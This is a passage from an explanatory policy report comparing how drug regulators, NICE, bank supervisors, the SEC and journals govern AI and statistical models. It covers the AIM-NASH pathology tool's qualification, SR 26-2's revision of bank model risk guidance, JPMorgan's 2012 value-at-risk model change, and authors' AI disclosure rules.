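Other results were weaker. The tool missed the margin when separating patients with little or no scarring (stages 0 and 1) from the rest, where the interval reached down to −0.129. Fewer than 1% of the cases had stage 0 fibrosis, so the study had little data for this comparison. The tool recognised more of the patients at stages 2 and 3, whom many trials aim to recruit, but it was worse at excluding patients at other stages. In a separate study, PathAI tested the coloured overlays that show pathologists where the tool has found each feature. The overlays for ballooning fell short of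 the target, and the EMA concluded that the study had formally failed. It accepted the overlays anyway because the pathologist also looks at the slide.

PathAI's comparison of the tool with individual pathologists is less relevant because the EMA expected one pathologist with the tool to replace a panel of three in real trials. At the EMA's request, PathAI compared the tool-assisted scores with those of a second panel. The tool stayed within the margin but did slightly worse than the panel. Published studies had also found better agreement between pathologists on fat and fibrosis than PathAI found with the tool, though differences in slides and methods make the results hard to compare. The EMA endorsed PathAI's overall conclusion but noted that some questions about clinical meaning remained.

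The tool can also change the result of a trial. When PathAI rescored a phase 2 trial of pegbelfermin with no pathologist involved, the drug had a statistically significant effect, which the original pathologists' scores had not shown. But in a trial of semaglutide, the lower doses looked less effective under the tool's scoring. The EMA was reassured that the changes went in both directions. That is some evidence against a built-in bias, but a sponsor could still score a trial both ways and report the better result, so the trial protocol should name the scoring method in advance.

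### The limits, and what the agencies published

The EMA's opinion covers only the locked version of the tool. The agency has no procedure for amending a qualification, so a drug company that uses AIM-NASH has to document every later change to the tool in its own marketing application. Several major changes might require PathAI to seek qualification again. The EMA also warned that the tool's performance could decline over time even if nobody altered it, and acknowledged that regulators do not yet have a satisfactory way to manage this. It advised drug companies to check whether a drug's measured effect changes when they use the AI's scores for the slides that pathologists rejected.

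All the validation data came from the United States, and PathAI chose the reference pathologists partly on the results of their earlier work for the company. The EMA recommended including pathologists from other regions in any future validation. It did not ask for a reference panel with no ties to PathAI, though that would have been useful.

The EMA's opinion is 71 pages long, and the agency arranged to publish it with the user manual, PathAI's briefing document, PathAI's answers to two rounds of questions and an overview of the public comments. Outsiders can therefore find the missed targets and see how PathAI explained them. The FDA's announcement gives no validation figures, only a statement that pathologists with the tool agreed with an expert consensus about as well as individual pathologists did. PathAI (2025) announced the decision under the tool's newer name, AIM-MASH AI Assist, so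 a search for the records needs to include both names.

### NICE and evidence for health technology appraisal

In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) assesses whether the health service should pay for drugs that regulators have approved. The evidence often includes economic models and comparisons between treatments that no trial has tested directly. NICE's *Our position on the use of AI in evidence generation and reporting* covers AI that helps produce this evidence, and applies to manufacturers and to the outside groups that review their submissions. It excludes the evaluation of products that themselves use AI, such as software that reads scans (NICE, 2024).

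NICE's opening condition, that AI methods "should only be used when there is demonstrable value from doing so", is stricter than anything in the FDA's draft. If a more familiar and explainable method might be robust enough, the company should present that analysis first and use the AI as a supplement. The company should also "clearly declare its use, explain the choice of method" and report how it used the AI, including what people contributed. NICE wants AI to add to human work, not replace it, and holds the submitting organisation accountable for everything in the submission.

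If a company uses machine learning on patient records to estimate how its drug compares with a rival's, NICE treats this as a higher-risk use because the estimate could strongly influence the decision. NICE says the company should vary its assumptions to see whether the answer changes, check the result against other suitable methods, and present it alongside the clinical evidence. Ideally, somebody independent would also run simulations before seeing the real outcomes, to test whether the method recovers the right answer from similar data. If AI extracted the information from the records, NICE says the company "must" report that in detail, though it uses "should" for nearly everything else.

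The statement is guidance, not law. Sonabend-Friend (2026), who works on NICE's evidence methods, describes position statements in *Guidance and plans for AI at NICE* as preliminary guidance for methods still in development, and lists them separately from the manuals that set out how NICE assesses technologies. A company that ignored the statement would probably face hard questions from NICE's committee, which might discount its evidence.

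NICE last reviewed the statement on 15 August 2024 and plans to replace it with a framework called "AI Methods for Evidence". The framework will have principles for all uses of AI and specific guidance for high-priority ones. NICE had not finished developing it by August 2026, so the 2024 statement still applies.

### The joint principles and Annex 22

The EMA and the FDA jointly issued ten principles for good AI practice in drug development in January 2026. They cover AI that produces or analyses evidence at any stage, from early research to manufacturing and side-effect monitoring. Under the principles, developers should, among other things, define a clear context of use, match their checks to the risk, document where data came from, monitor the system over its life, and explain its performance and limitations in plain language. The principles have no legal force of their own and are too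 general to settle whether a given test is good enough. They are more useful as a sign that a sponsor can prepare one body of evidence for both agencies, as PathAI largely did.

Annex 22 is much more specific than the joint principles. It is part of the European Union's guide to good manufacturing practice, which inspectors use to judge whether a drug factory meets its legal obligations, so a final version would also have far more force. The restrictions described here come from the draft that the European Commission published for consultation in July 2025, and a manufacturer should check the current wording before relying on them.

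The draft covers AI models in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. The manufacturer has to describe the model's intended use, test it on independent data, and set acceptance criteria at least as high as the performance of the process the model replaces. The model also has to be static, so that it does not keep learning during use, and deterministic, so that the same input always produces the same output. The FDA's hypothetical system for checking the fill level of vials could meet both conditions.

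### Generative AI, whose answers vary

Generative AI usually fails the second condition, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. The Annex 22 draft also states by name that generative AI should not be used in critical applications, so adjusting the settings until the answers stop varying would not make it acceptable there. In other applications, a manufacturer may use generative AI if a qualified person takes responsibility for checking that the output is suitable. The draft is stricter than the American bank guidance, which leaves generative AI out of its scope without telling banks to avoid it.

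A ban on variable output lets an inspector repeat a test and expect the same result, but a deterministic model can still be unstable. When PathAI ran AIM-NASH five separate times, presumably on the same images, the scores agreed perfectly. When three sites scanned the same slides on the same model of scanner, the scores agreed only 85% to 91% of the time, depending on the feature. PathAI had hoped to show agreement above 85% for all four features, but could do so statistically only for ballooning. Tiny differences between scans changed some scores, which a test on identical files could not have revealed.

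NICE has no equivalent ban. A company could submit evidence produced with the help of a language model if the evidence met the general conditions on value, validation and human involvement. NICE's *How this position statement was developed* describes possible uses of AI, but NICE cautions that listing a use does not mean accepting the method. In a later report on generative AI in economic modelling, NICE set out early principles of good practice that it intends to add to its position. The joint EMA and FDA principles have no separate rule for generative AI.

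The FDA took another approach in a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices, published in August 2026. The paper grades a device's risk by how independently it acts and how serious the consequences of an error would be. This is close to model risk in the drug guidance, except that independence from people replaces model influence. The FDA is also considering whether to assess a device's competence instead of trying to test every input. A discussion paper creates no requirements, so developers can't treat this as an accepted route to market.

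The two approaches would treat the same model differently. Under the Annex 22 draft, a language model that decided whether to release a batch of medicine would be unacceptable however well it performed. Under the FDA's grading, it would be high risk because it acts alone and a mistake could injure patients, but the developer could in principle lower the risk by having a person make the decision. Part of the difference comes from the setting. A camera on a production line records much the same images every day, and a manufacturer can often use a conventional model instead. A device that answers patients' questions may receive sentences that nobody has typed before.

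Testing competence resembles examining a doctor, who qualifies after handling a sample of cases well. A good result is weak evidence about kinds of cases that the sample left out. A model's answers can also vary between runs. If a model answers a question correctly nine times in ten, a tester who asks once will probably record a pass, but there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten patients asking the same question gets a wrong answer. A developer should therefore repeat the same cases and report how often the answer changes, as well as the average score.

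Grading AI tools by how independently they act also depends on an honest description of the human's job. A pathologist accepts or rejects every AIM-NASH score, but the two-point rule and the rarity of rejections suggest that the tool is less dependent on people than this makes it look. Reviewers should ask how often people overrule a system, and whether the rules let them do so when they disagree only slightly.

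### Whether to ask for a reason to use AI at all

Of these bodies, only NICE requires applicants to justify using AI. In its draft guidance, the FDA asks sponsors why they chose a particular modelling approach, but not why they used AI, and the joint principles don't require a case for AI over other methods either. The Annex 22 draft forbids some uses and requires the rest to perform at least as well as the process they replace. A manufacturer that meets these conditions doesn't have to show that the change is worthwhile.

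NICE's committees have limited time, and an opaque method is harder for them and for patient groups to question. If a standard regression gives the same answer as a neural network, the network adds work for everyone who checks it. Requiring the simpler analysis first also makes it harder for a company to try several complicated methods and present the one that favours its drug.

The requirement has drawbacks, though. Almost any company can write a paragraph about speed or efficiency without showing that the output is right. A company with a good method may leave it out, or describe it as ordinary statistics, if the word "AI" brings extra questions. The established method may also be poor. Pathologists working alone agreed with the expert panel on lobular inflammation with a kappa of only 0.297, so a rule that favoured established practice could have kept a better tool out of trials.

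The comparison with a simpler method is the most useful part of NICE's requirement because a reviewer can check it. PathAI's comparison supports using the tool for inflammation and ballooning, where it improved agreement. The case for using it for fibrosis is weaker, because the main benefit there would be consistency and saved time. Reviewers given only a written explanation would probably have been told that the whole tool was more accurate. Requiring a comparison with a simpler method would make sense whenever the AI's output could change the decision, and a simple declaration would be enough when it could not.

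## Recording and challenging a model in a bank

American bank supervisors expect a large bank to list its models, test them and let independent experts challenge them. The bank does this work internally and keeps records, which examiners may inspect. The supervisors' guidance does not require the bank to tell customers, investors or anyone else about its models. If the bank and its examiners miss a bad model, the public may therefore not find out about it either.

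The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the original guidance in 2011. Bankers usually call it SR 11-7, after its covering letter, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and also supervises banks, replaced it with SR 26-2. The new text is 12 pages, down from 21, and leaves more to each bank's judgement. The old text no longer applies, but it is still worth reading as a manual because it explains how to do several jobs that the new one only names.

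The FDA uses "model risk" for a grade that combines influence and consequence, whereas the agencies now define it as the potential for adverse financial consequences from decisions based on a model's output. In 2011 the Federal Reserve also counted damage to a bank's reputation. A lending model that wrongly refuses good applicants in one town may damage the bank's reputation but lose it very little money, so the narrower definition gives the bank's model staff less reason to look for that error. Fair-lending law could still apply to the refusals.

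A hypothetical bank has $80 billion in assets, including $12 billion of mortgages. It builds a model to forecast how many mortgage borrowers will default in the next year, and will use the forecast to price new loans and decide how much money to set aside for losses.

### Deciding what counts as a model, and listing it

Under SR 26-2, a model has to be complex, apply statistical, economic or financial theory, and produce quantitative estimates. The mortgage model meets this definition, but a rule that refuses any loan above 95% of a house's price probably does not, because the agencies exclude rule-based software with no such theory behind it. If the bank's statisticians chose 95% by studying past defaults, though, theory did shape the rule, and it is less clear whether the rule counts as a model.

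The 2011 definition did not mention complexity and covered nearly any method that turned data into quantitative estimates, including methods whose inputs were expert judgements. Sullivan & Cromwell's memo *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) suggests that the agencies wanted to bring fewer systems under the guidance and give banks more certainty. A narrower definition saves work on trivial tools, but somebody can mistype a formula in a simple spreadsheet as easily as in a complicated one. The Federal Reserve warned in 2011 that spreadsheets and other tools that staff build for themselves are particularly prone to model risk, whereas SR 26-2 mentions spreadsheets as a place to find calculations that don't count as models.

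The bank then enters the model in its inventory, a central record of all its models. SR 26-2 describes an inventory as common industry practice and calls only for enough information to understand the risks. The 2011 text has a much more useful list of what to record, which the mortgage model's entry could follow.

| What the inventory records | Entry for the mortgage model |
|---|---|
| Purpose and products | Forecasts defaults over 12 months on fixed-rate home loans |
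| Use and restrictions | Pricing and loss reserves; staff may not use it for rental property |
| Inputs and their sources | Borrowers' payment records; a house-price forecast from the bank's economics team |
| Outputs | A default probability for each loan, which the loss-reserve model uses |
| Condition | Working; last updated in March; one overdue test, logged as an exception to policy |
| People | Names of the developer, the validator and the manager who answers for its use |
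| Validation | Completed in February; next one due the following February |
| Expected life | Three years |

In 2011 the agencies also wanted one named party to keep the list for the whole firm, with a separate entry for any variation that needed its own validation. They wanted the list to include models under development and recently retired models. SR 26-2 mentions only models under development or in use, but retired models are worth keeping on record because rerunning the old model is the quickest way to check a surprisingly reassuring result from a new one.

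### Grading its materiality

The bank cannot examine every model with equal care, so it grades each one by materiality. SR 26-2 divides materiality into exposure (how much the output matters to business decisions) and purpose (what kind of job the model does). A bank can often measure exposure by the size of the portfolio. If the true default rate is half a percentage point above the forecast, and the bank loses 40% of the value of each loan in default, the unexpected loss is $24 million on $12 billion of mortgages, but only $100,000 on a $50 million portfolio.

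A model's purpose alone can raise its grade. The agencies generally regard a model as riskier if the bank uses it to meet regulatory requirements or manage financial risk. The mortgage model is highly material on both counts, whereas a forecast of queues at branches would be immaterial. The bank may only need to identify an immaterial model, monitor its performance and watch for circumstances that would make it more material.

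The agencies use "inherent risk" to mean how likely a model is to be wrong, which materiality does not cover. Inherent risk rises with complexity, the number and importance of assumptions, and poor data. A bank considers inherent risk and materiality together to judge overall model risk. According to Sullivan & Cromwell, earlier guidance mentioned materiality without explaining how to assess it, so the newer, shorter text is more helpful on this point.

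Exposure differs somewhat from the FDA's model influence, which is how much a decision depends on the model. A forecast that covers the whole mortgage portfolio has high exposure even if the bank also consults two other forecasts before it acts. An examiner who wants to know the model's influence would have to ask about those other forecasts separately.

### Validating it

A bank generally validates a model before first using it. If the bank needs the model urgently, it can start using it before validation, but it should then tell the people who rely on the output about the model's limitations, and either restrict the model's use or monitor it more closely.

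The first part of validation is conceptual soundness, which covers the design, the assumptions and the choice of data. If the bank trained its mortgage model on loans from years of rising house prices, validators should ask what the model could have learned about falling prices. They can also change one input slightly and see how much the output changes. If raising the unemployment rate from 5% to 5.1% lifted the default forecast from 2% to 3%, the model would probably be unstable. For some models, such as those built with machine learning, there may be little theory to assess. Under SR 26-2, validators may then find it more practical to use measures of interpretability or compare the model with others.

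Outcomes analysis compares the model's output with what happened. A common form is back-testing, in which validators use a period that the developers did not use to build the model. Suppose the mortgage model predicted 200 defaults among 10,000 loans, and 260 borrowers defaulted. If defaults were independent and the model were right, the number would usually fall between about 173 and 227, so 260 would be strong evidence against the model. But borrowers often work for the same employers, and one factory closure can cause dozens of defaults. The range expected by chance is therefore wider, and the validators have to work out how much wider before they conclude that the model is wrong.

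The 2011 guidance gives more detail on what to do when a model's predictions are wrong. Validators should find out whether the developers omitted an important factor, specified the model wrongly, or whether the error was due to chance. When developers adjust a model, the bank should run both the original and the adjusted version and compare them with real outcomes. If the adjusted version does no better, it probably needs more work before it replaces the original. For forecasts with long horizons, the bank should also watch early signs, such as borrowers who miss their first few payments, while it waits for the full results.

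Monitoring continues for as long as the bank uses the model, because customers, products and markets change. How often staff overrule the model is a useful sign of whether it still works well. In 2011 the Federal Reserve told banks to record these overrides and track how they turned out. If loan officers reject the mortgage model's answer in a third of cases and are usually right, the bank should rebuild the model.

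### Challenging it and writing it down

Effective challenge is the supervisors' term for critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to force changes. A junior analyst may spot that the mortgage model ignores falling house prices, but if the head of lending can overrule her without giving a reason, the bank doesn't have effective challenge. A practical test of standing in the 2011 text is whether the bank has a record of changing models, or how it uses them, as a result of validation, and an examiner can ask for examples.

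Staff who use a model also challenge it, but the Federal Reserve pointed out in 2011 that they are less likely to question a result that benefits them. Loan officers whose bonuses depend on lending will complain about a model that refuses too many applicants, but probably not about one that approves too many. A bank that treats a lack of complaints as evidence of accuracy will tend to miss errors that make its business look safer or more profitable. The Federal Reserve's remedy was to get criticism from people outside the business line and to tie validators' pay to the quality of their reviews.

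The bank also documents the model's design and limitations, the tests and any changes that followed. A good validation report opens by summarising the model's purpose, results and main weaknesses in terms an executive can follow. In 2011 the agencies recognised that developers who know a model well may see little point in documenting it, and asked banks to give them an incentive to do so. The record matters most after those developers have left, when a new team has to find out why someone excluded rental properties.

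### Vendor models

Banks buy many of their models, and the agencies expect them to manage the risk even when the vendor keeps the code and training data secret. If the invented bank bought its mortgage model, it would still need to understand the design and development data as well as it could, then compare the forecasts with what happened to its own borrowers. Results from the vendor's other customers would be weaker evidence, because those customers may lend to different kinds of borrowers.

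In 2011 the agencies suggested that a bank without access to a vendor's code rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking. The bank could feed the model pairs of invented borrowers who differ only in income and see how the score changes, or run a simple model of its own on the same loans and compare the results. Both methods use only the model's inputs and outputs, so they can show that it behaves strangely without showing why. They can also miss a fault that appears only in unusual cases.

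The agencies are also revising their broader guidance on suppliers. According to The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance* (2026), the agencies think banks have applied the 2023 version too broadly and treated its wording as prescriptive. Under the proposed replacement, a bank would match its checks to the risk of each supplier, and could accept some remaining risk where reducing it is impractical or alternatives are few. That may be realistic, but a bank with only one possible vendor for an important model has very little power to demand information about it. Public comments were due by 16 November 2026.

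### Aggregate risk

A bank can validate each of its models separately and still misjudge their combined risk. SR 26-2 therefore asks banks to consider aggregate risk, which arises when models use one another's outputs or rely on the same assumptions, data or methods.

Suppose the invented bank has a second model that estimates how much it will lose on each mortgage in default. Both models use the economics team's house-price forecast. The first predicts that 2% of the loans by value will default, and the second that the bank will lose 25% of the value of each. The expected loss on $12 billion of mortgages is therefore $60 million. If house prices fall unexpectedly, defaults might rise to 4% and the loss on each to 40%, which would bring the total loss to $192 million. The default rate would be 2 times the prediction and the loss on each default 1.6 times, and because the two are multiplied,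 the total would be 3.2 times the estimate.

The shared forecast also makes the two models much more likely to fail together. If each had an independent 5% chance of failing badly, both would fail in 1 case in 400. If instead both failed whenever the house-price forecast was bad, and only then, they would fail together in 1 case in 20. Someone with a complete inventory can find such links by sorting it by input. Without one, validators might compare the two models, see that both give reassuring answers, and treat the agreement as confirmation.

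### What the agencies changed in April 2026

The most important changes concern how firmly the agencies expect a bank to do this work.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | All that the Federal Reserve and the OCC supervise, in proportion to size and model use | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| Review | At least once a year for each model | No fixed interval |
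| Independence | Validators generally do not build or use the model and have no stake in the verdict | Enough independence to stay objective |
| Documentation | Detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with the model to understand it | "Adequate", with no stated level of detail |
| Board | Approves model policies, itself or through delegates, and reviews them annually | No specific duties |
| Vendor models | Plans in case the vendor withdraws or stops supporting the model | No mention of such plans |
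| Non-compliance | No statement that it is free of consequences | No supervisory criticism |
| Generative and agentic AI | No mention | Outside the scope |

A bank below the $30 billion threshold may still need the guidance if its models are unusually widespread and complex, or if it does things that a traditional community bank does not. According to Sullivan & Cromwell, the FDIC set a threshold of $1 billion when it adopted the 2011 text in 2017. The firm thinks the $30 billion figure matches the OCC's dividing line for community banks.

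The agencies had some reason to delete the strict wording on independence. The 2011 text already allowed developers to do part of the validation if an independent party reviewed it, and warned against treating independence as an end in itself. A separate department can be useless if its staff do not understand the model. But an examiner can check a reporting line in a few minutes, and may need weeks to decide whether somebody was "sufficiently" objective. *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* (2026), a memo by the consultancy Patomak, notes that the agencies also deleted the term "model owner", which meant the person accountable for a model's use and performance. Banks would be wise to keep that role, and probably the annual review of their most material models.

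The promise of no supervisory criticism goes further than saying that the guidance isn't binding. SR 11-7 wasn't formally binding either, but Sullivan & Cromwell say its references to supervisory expectations left banks unsure what would happen if they departed from it. An examiner who finds that the invented bank never validated its mortgage model can't simply cite SR 26-2, and would have to argue that relying on the model was unsafe or broke a law. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) says that non-compliance "alone" will not bring criticism, which is probably the clearest way to read the promise.

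The agencies attribute the revision to their supervisory experience, feedback from the industry and advances in modelling. They wanted model risk management to fit each bank's size and risks. The OCC's bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that the agency told community banks in 2025 that they did not have to validate their models every year. A small bank with three simple models probably gained little from paperwork that supervisors had designed for large banks.

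The objection is that the agencies relaxed the rules for large banks as well. A related dispute is over recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks in general. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat asked regulators to scrap those policies because they could obstruct oversight of risks from AI. The same concern applies to models. Errors in a model often do no visible harm while markets are calm, which is the best time to fix the model but also when an examiner would find it hardest to prove that a practice is unsafe.

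### Footnote 3 and generative AI

In footnote 3 of SR 26-2, the agencies call generative and agentic AI "novel and rapidly evolving" and exclude them from the guidance. (Agentic AI carries out tasks with little human direction, such as moving money between accounts.) The principles still apply to other AI models, such as a neural network that predicts defaults. The bank's general risk management should determine the controls for anything excluded.

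Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in May that she expected other risk-management practices to support the adoption of generative and agentic AI. She also called for a review of whether the Federal Reserve's guidance on AI was "fit for the future", according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*. The agencies had a good reason not to extend the old guidance to these systems, because a validator can compare a default forecast with the number of defaults, but a chatbot's advice to a customer has no equally simple outcome to check it against.

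Critics mostly accept this but object to the lack of a replacement. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* says that removing an ill-fitting framework was sound, but that leaving nothing in its place is dangerous. Its author expects examiners to keep asking banks how they test and challenge generative AI. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, similarly argues that banks still have to confront the risks. Both points seem right, so a bank has to prepare for questions without knowing what would count as a good answer.

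The OCC said in April that the agencies would soon issue a request for information on model risk, with particular attention to AI. Such a request gathers opinions and creates no rules. In June the agencies were still planning to issue it, according to CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, and there is no sign that they have done so since. The FDIC has separately asked for views on its examinations of banks' information technology. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that the FDIC wants to know how examiners can tell unsafe adoption of new technology from controlled experiments.

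By June, examiners were having banks map their use of AI in higher-risk areas such as lending and sanctions screening, and asking whether banks could shut a system down, CNA reports. In October they also asked whether a bank could audit the decisions of AI agents and stop them from exceeding their authority, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). Both accounts rely on unnamed sources. State supervisors, who oversee about 79% of American banks, have published their questions. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) describes the questions, documents and risk tiers that their umbrella group released in September.

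The OCC published its own framework for examiners on 4 November and announced it in a bulletin, *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026), whose title is the federal government's new term for AI. In the framework, the OCC (2026) suggests grading a system by the consequences of failure, how much decision-making the bank hands over to it, and the degree of human oversight, with less weight on technical sophistication. A simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts. SR 26-2 would probably exclude the simple agent on two grounds, as rule-based software and as agentic AI, so the new framework fills a gap.

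Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), a law firm summary, describes four risk tiers. Examiners assign them by considering seven factors, including whether an action can be reversed and how sensitive the data are. The summary also reports the OCC's view that traditional point-in-time validation may be insufficient when outputs vary or a vendor changes the system. After a vendor updates a language model, earlier test results describe a version the bank no longer uses. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026) adds that existing vendors may introduce AI functions or change the underlying model without any change to the contract. It suggests that banks negotiate for notice of such changes, the right to audit, and a clear division of liability.

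Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that certain principles of model risk management "may be instructive" for generative AI, with the scope, frequency and independence of the work adapted to each use. A bank may also document what a system is designed to do, which data it can reach and when a person may need to review or suspend it. But the OCC's framework creates no new expectations for banks, and the OCC does not expect them to assess themselves against it. As of mid-November 2026, federal supervisors have not issued banks a generative AI counterpart to SR 26-2.

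The OCC discloses in a footnote to the framework that it prepared the document with the help of AI and that a human reviewed, edited and approved the content. Many organisations disclose less, but the footnote does not show which parts the AI wrote or how much the reviewer changed.

Britain is stricter about models in general. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published supervisory statement SS1/23 in May 2023, and it took effect a year later. It covers firms with permission to use their own models to calculate the capital they must hold. The statement is not law either, but the authority expects each firm to make a named senior manager responsible for its model risk framework, which gives that manager a personal reason to take it seriously. One of the statement's five principles is devoted to independent validation. Its definition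 of a model includes methods with qualitative output and does not exclude generative AI, so a language model that summarises a borrower's finances could be covered. The authority also asks firms to consider similar controls for important rule-based methods that are not models, which the American agencies now leave out.

### JPMorgan's change of model in 2012

JPMorgan Chase changed a model in its Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's surplus deposits, nine months after SR 11-7 was issued. The office's London traders held a large portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies default. The portfolio's losses became known as the London Whale affair. JPMorgan published the findings of its own task force in January 2013, and a Senate subcommittee that investigated the losses reported in March.

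The model calculated value at risk (VaR), an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose over a set period in all but the worst cases. JPMorgan used a one-day period and a 95% confidence level, so if the model was right, losses should have exceeded the estimate on about one day in twenty. VaR does not show how large the losses on those days might be. Banks set limits on VaR, and traders who exceed a limit normally have to reduce their positions or get permission to keep them.

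In January 2012 the office's VaR rose enough to put the whole bank over its limit for several days. At the end of the month the bank began using a new model for the office, and the office's reported VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million. The breach ended, although the traders had not made the portfolio any safer. They then bought more, and by the end of March the net size of their positions had roughly tripled since the start of the year, to $157 billion.

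On the simplifying assumption that daily gains and losses followed a normal distribution, a correct VaR of $132 million would mean losses above the new model's $66 million on about one day in five. That is about 12 days in a quarter with 60 trading days, compared with the 3 expected under a correct figure. Testing both models side by side on past results could therefore have raised doubts fairly quickly. JPMorgan's model reviewers did only limited back-testing before they approved the change, and the investment office pressed them to hurry.

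The new model ran on a series of spreadsheets, and staff copied data between them by hand. The task force found a mistake in one formula. To measure how much a rate had changed, the spreadsheet should have divided the change by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum:

intended: (new − old) ÷ ((new + old) ÷ 2)

used: (new − old) ÷ (new + old)

If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the correct answer would be about 9.5%, but the spreadsheet would give about 4.8%. The formula halved every change, which made the market look calmer and lowered the VaR. The mistake may not explain the whole fall, because the new model also used different methods and the traders had believed that the old one overstated their risk. Still, the mistake shows why the agencies had warned about spreadsheets a year before. Under SR 26-2 the VaR model would still count as a model, but a careless bank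 might classify one of the model's spreadsheets as simple arithmetic and leave it untested.

The people closest to the model had little reason to question a result that brought them back within their limit. The OCC could have questioned it. According to the Senate subcommittee, JPMorgan had told the agency about the breaches and the coming change of model, but the OCC did not follow up at the time. Even a reviewer with full legal access to a bank's records has to recognize which of hundreds of notices matters.

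On 13 April, JPMorgan published its first-quarter results and gave the office's average VaR as $67 million, without mentioning the new model. On 10 May, it disclosed trading losses of about $2 billion, went back to the old model, and changed the average for the same quarter to $129 million. Investors got the higher figure 27 days after the original one and more than three months after the model changed.

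The portfolio lost at least $6.2 billion. In September 2013 JPMorgan agreed to pay about $920 million to American and British regulators, including $200 million to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees what companies tell investors. In October it agreed to pay a further $100 million to the American derivatives regulator. The SEC's order concerned weak controls over how traders valued their positions, and the misstated first-quarter results that followed. JPMorgan admitted breaking securities law, but the SEC did not penalize it for changing the VaR model or for failing to mention the change in April.

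### Telling investors about a changed model

Unlike the supervisors' guidance, the SEC's rule on market risk is binding and requires public disclosure. Item 305 of Regulation S-K requires all but the smallest companies to give investors quantitative information about their market risk. Value at risk (VaR) is one of three methods they may choose. A company that uses it must also describe the model and its main assumptions.

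If the company changes the method or key features of the model, and the effect is material, it has to explain why in its annual report and give figures that allow a comparison. It can recalculate the previous year's figures with the new method, or report the current year under both methods alongside the previous year under the old one. Either way, a reader can separate changes in the portfolio from changes in the measurement. In quarterly reports, the company has to discuss material changes since the end of the last financial year.

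Applied to JPMorgan's first quarter, the comparison would have shown $67 million next to $129 million. An investor could have asked why the same portfolio looked half as risky without understanding credit derivatives or seeing the bank's code. The rule does not require the company to publish its validation results, and the comparison alone would not have revealed the faulty formula, but it would have given outsiders a reason to press for an explanation.

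The case illustrates two weaknesses in the rule. The company makes the first decision about whether a change is material, although an investor or the SEC can dispute it later. The rule also applies to annual and quarterly reports, but the $67 million appeared in an earnings release, which many investors read first. A stronger rule would require the company to give the comparison wherever it publishes the figure.

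## Declaring AI use in a journal manuscript

Journals usually require researchers to declare any AI they used to prepare a paper, and may print the declaration. It tends to be short, often two sentences that name a chatbot and a task. Journals wrote these rules mainly for drafting, whereas the FDA's guidance doesn't cover the drafting of a submission. The evidence suggests that most authors who use AI don't declare it.

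Journal rules on AI use are common. According to *Artificial intelligence policies in neurology journals*, 96 of 100 neurology journals require authors to disclose AI use at submission, and 97 do not accept AI tools as authors. Many journals follow guidance from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) or the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE). ICMJE (2026) added a section on AI to its recommendations in January.

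In this invented example, a doctor in Lisbon has built a machine-learning model that predicts which pneumonia patients will return to hospital within 30 days. English is her second language, and she used a chatbot for several tasks while writing her paper on it.

### Which uses to declare

The publisher Elsevier updated its *Generative AI policies for journals* in June 2026. The policies are detailed enough to apply to each use of AI in the doctor's paper separately.

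| What the doctor did | What Elsevier asks for |
|---|---|
| Ran a spelling and grammar checker | Nothing |
| Organised her references with a reference manager's ordinary functions | Nothing |
| Had a chatbot reorganise her Discussion section | An entry in the AI declaration |
| Had it translate two paragraphs from Portuguese | An entry in the declaration; someone who knows both languages and the science should check the translation |
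| Had it draw a flow chart of the study | An entry in the declaration, and a note in the caption with the tool, the version and how she used it |
| Had it write code for the analysis | A detailed account in the Methods section |
| Built the prediction model | A reproducible account in the Methods section |

The first and third rows can be hard to tell apart. Elsevier exempts basic checks of grammar, spelling and punctuation, but asks for a declaration when a tool makes substantive changes to sentence structure or organisation. A chatbot asked to fix the grammar will often rearrange sentences too, so the doctor could need to declare its use even if she only wanted a grammar check.

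Springer Nature, which publishes Nature, exempts "AI-assisted copy editing" from declaration, according to *Journal-policy landscape on AI authorship (2025–2026)*, a comparison of publishers' rules. The exemption covers changes to the readability and style of text that a person wrote. The doctor's reorganised Discussion might therefore need a declaration in an Elsevier journal but not in Nature. ICMJE has no clear exemption. Its *C. Editors' Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI* says that using AI to correct grammar is "generally viewed as acceptable", but the same passage says authors should disclose if and how they used AI. A hurried author could easily miss that an acceptable use can still need declaring.

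*Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) proposes ending the copy-editing exemption and having authors disclose every use of a large language model (LLM) that affected the final text. That rule would be easier to follow, but readers would see a declaration on nearly every paper and learn little from it. Aldawsari (2026), in *Disclosure in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, objects that yes-or-no statements don't distinguish minor language help from uses that shape how authors interpret their data, and suggests matching the disclosure to the risk, which seems better. The doctor could tick a box for the language help and write a full account of the code, because a mistake in the code could change her results.

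### Where the statement goes and what it names

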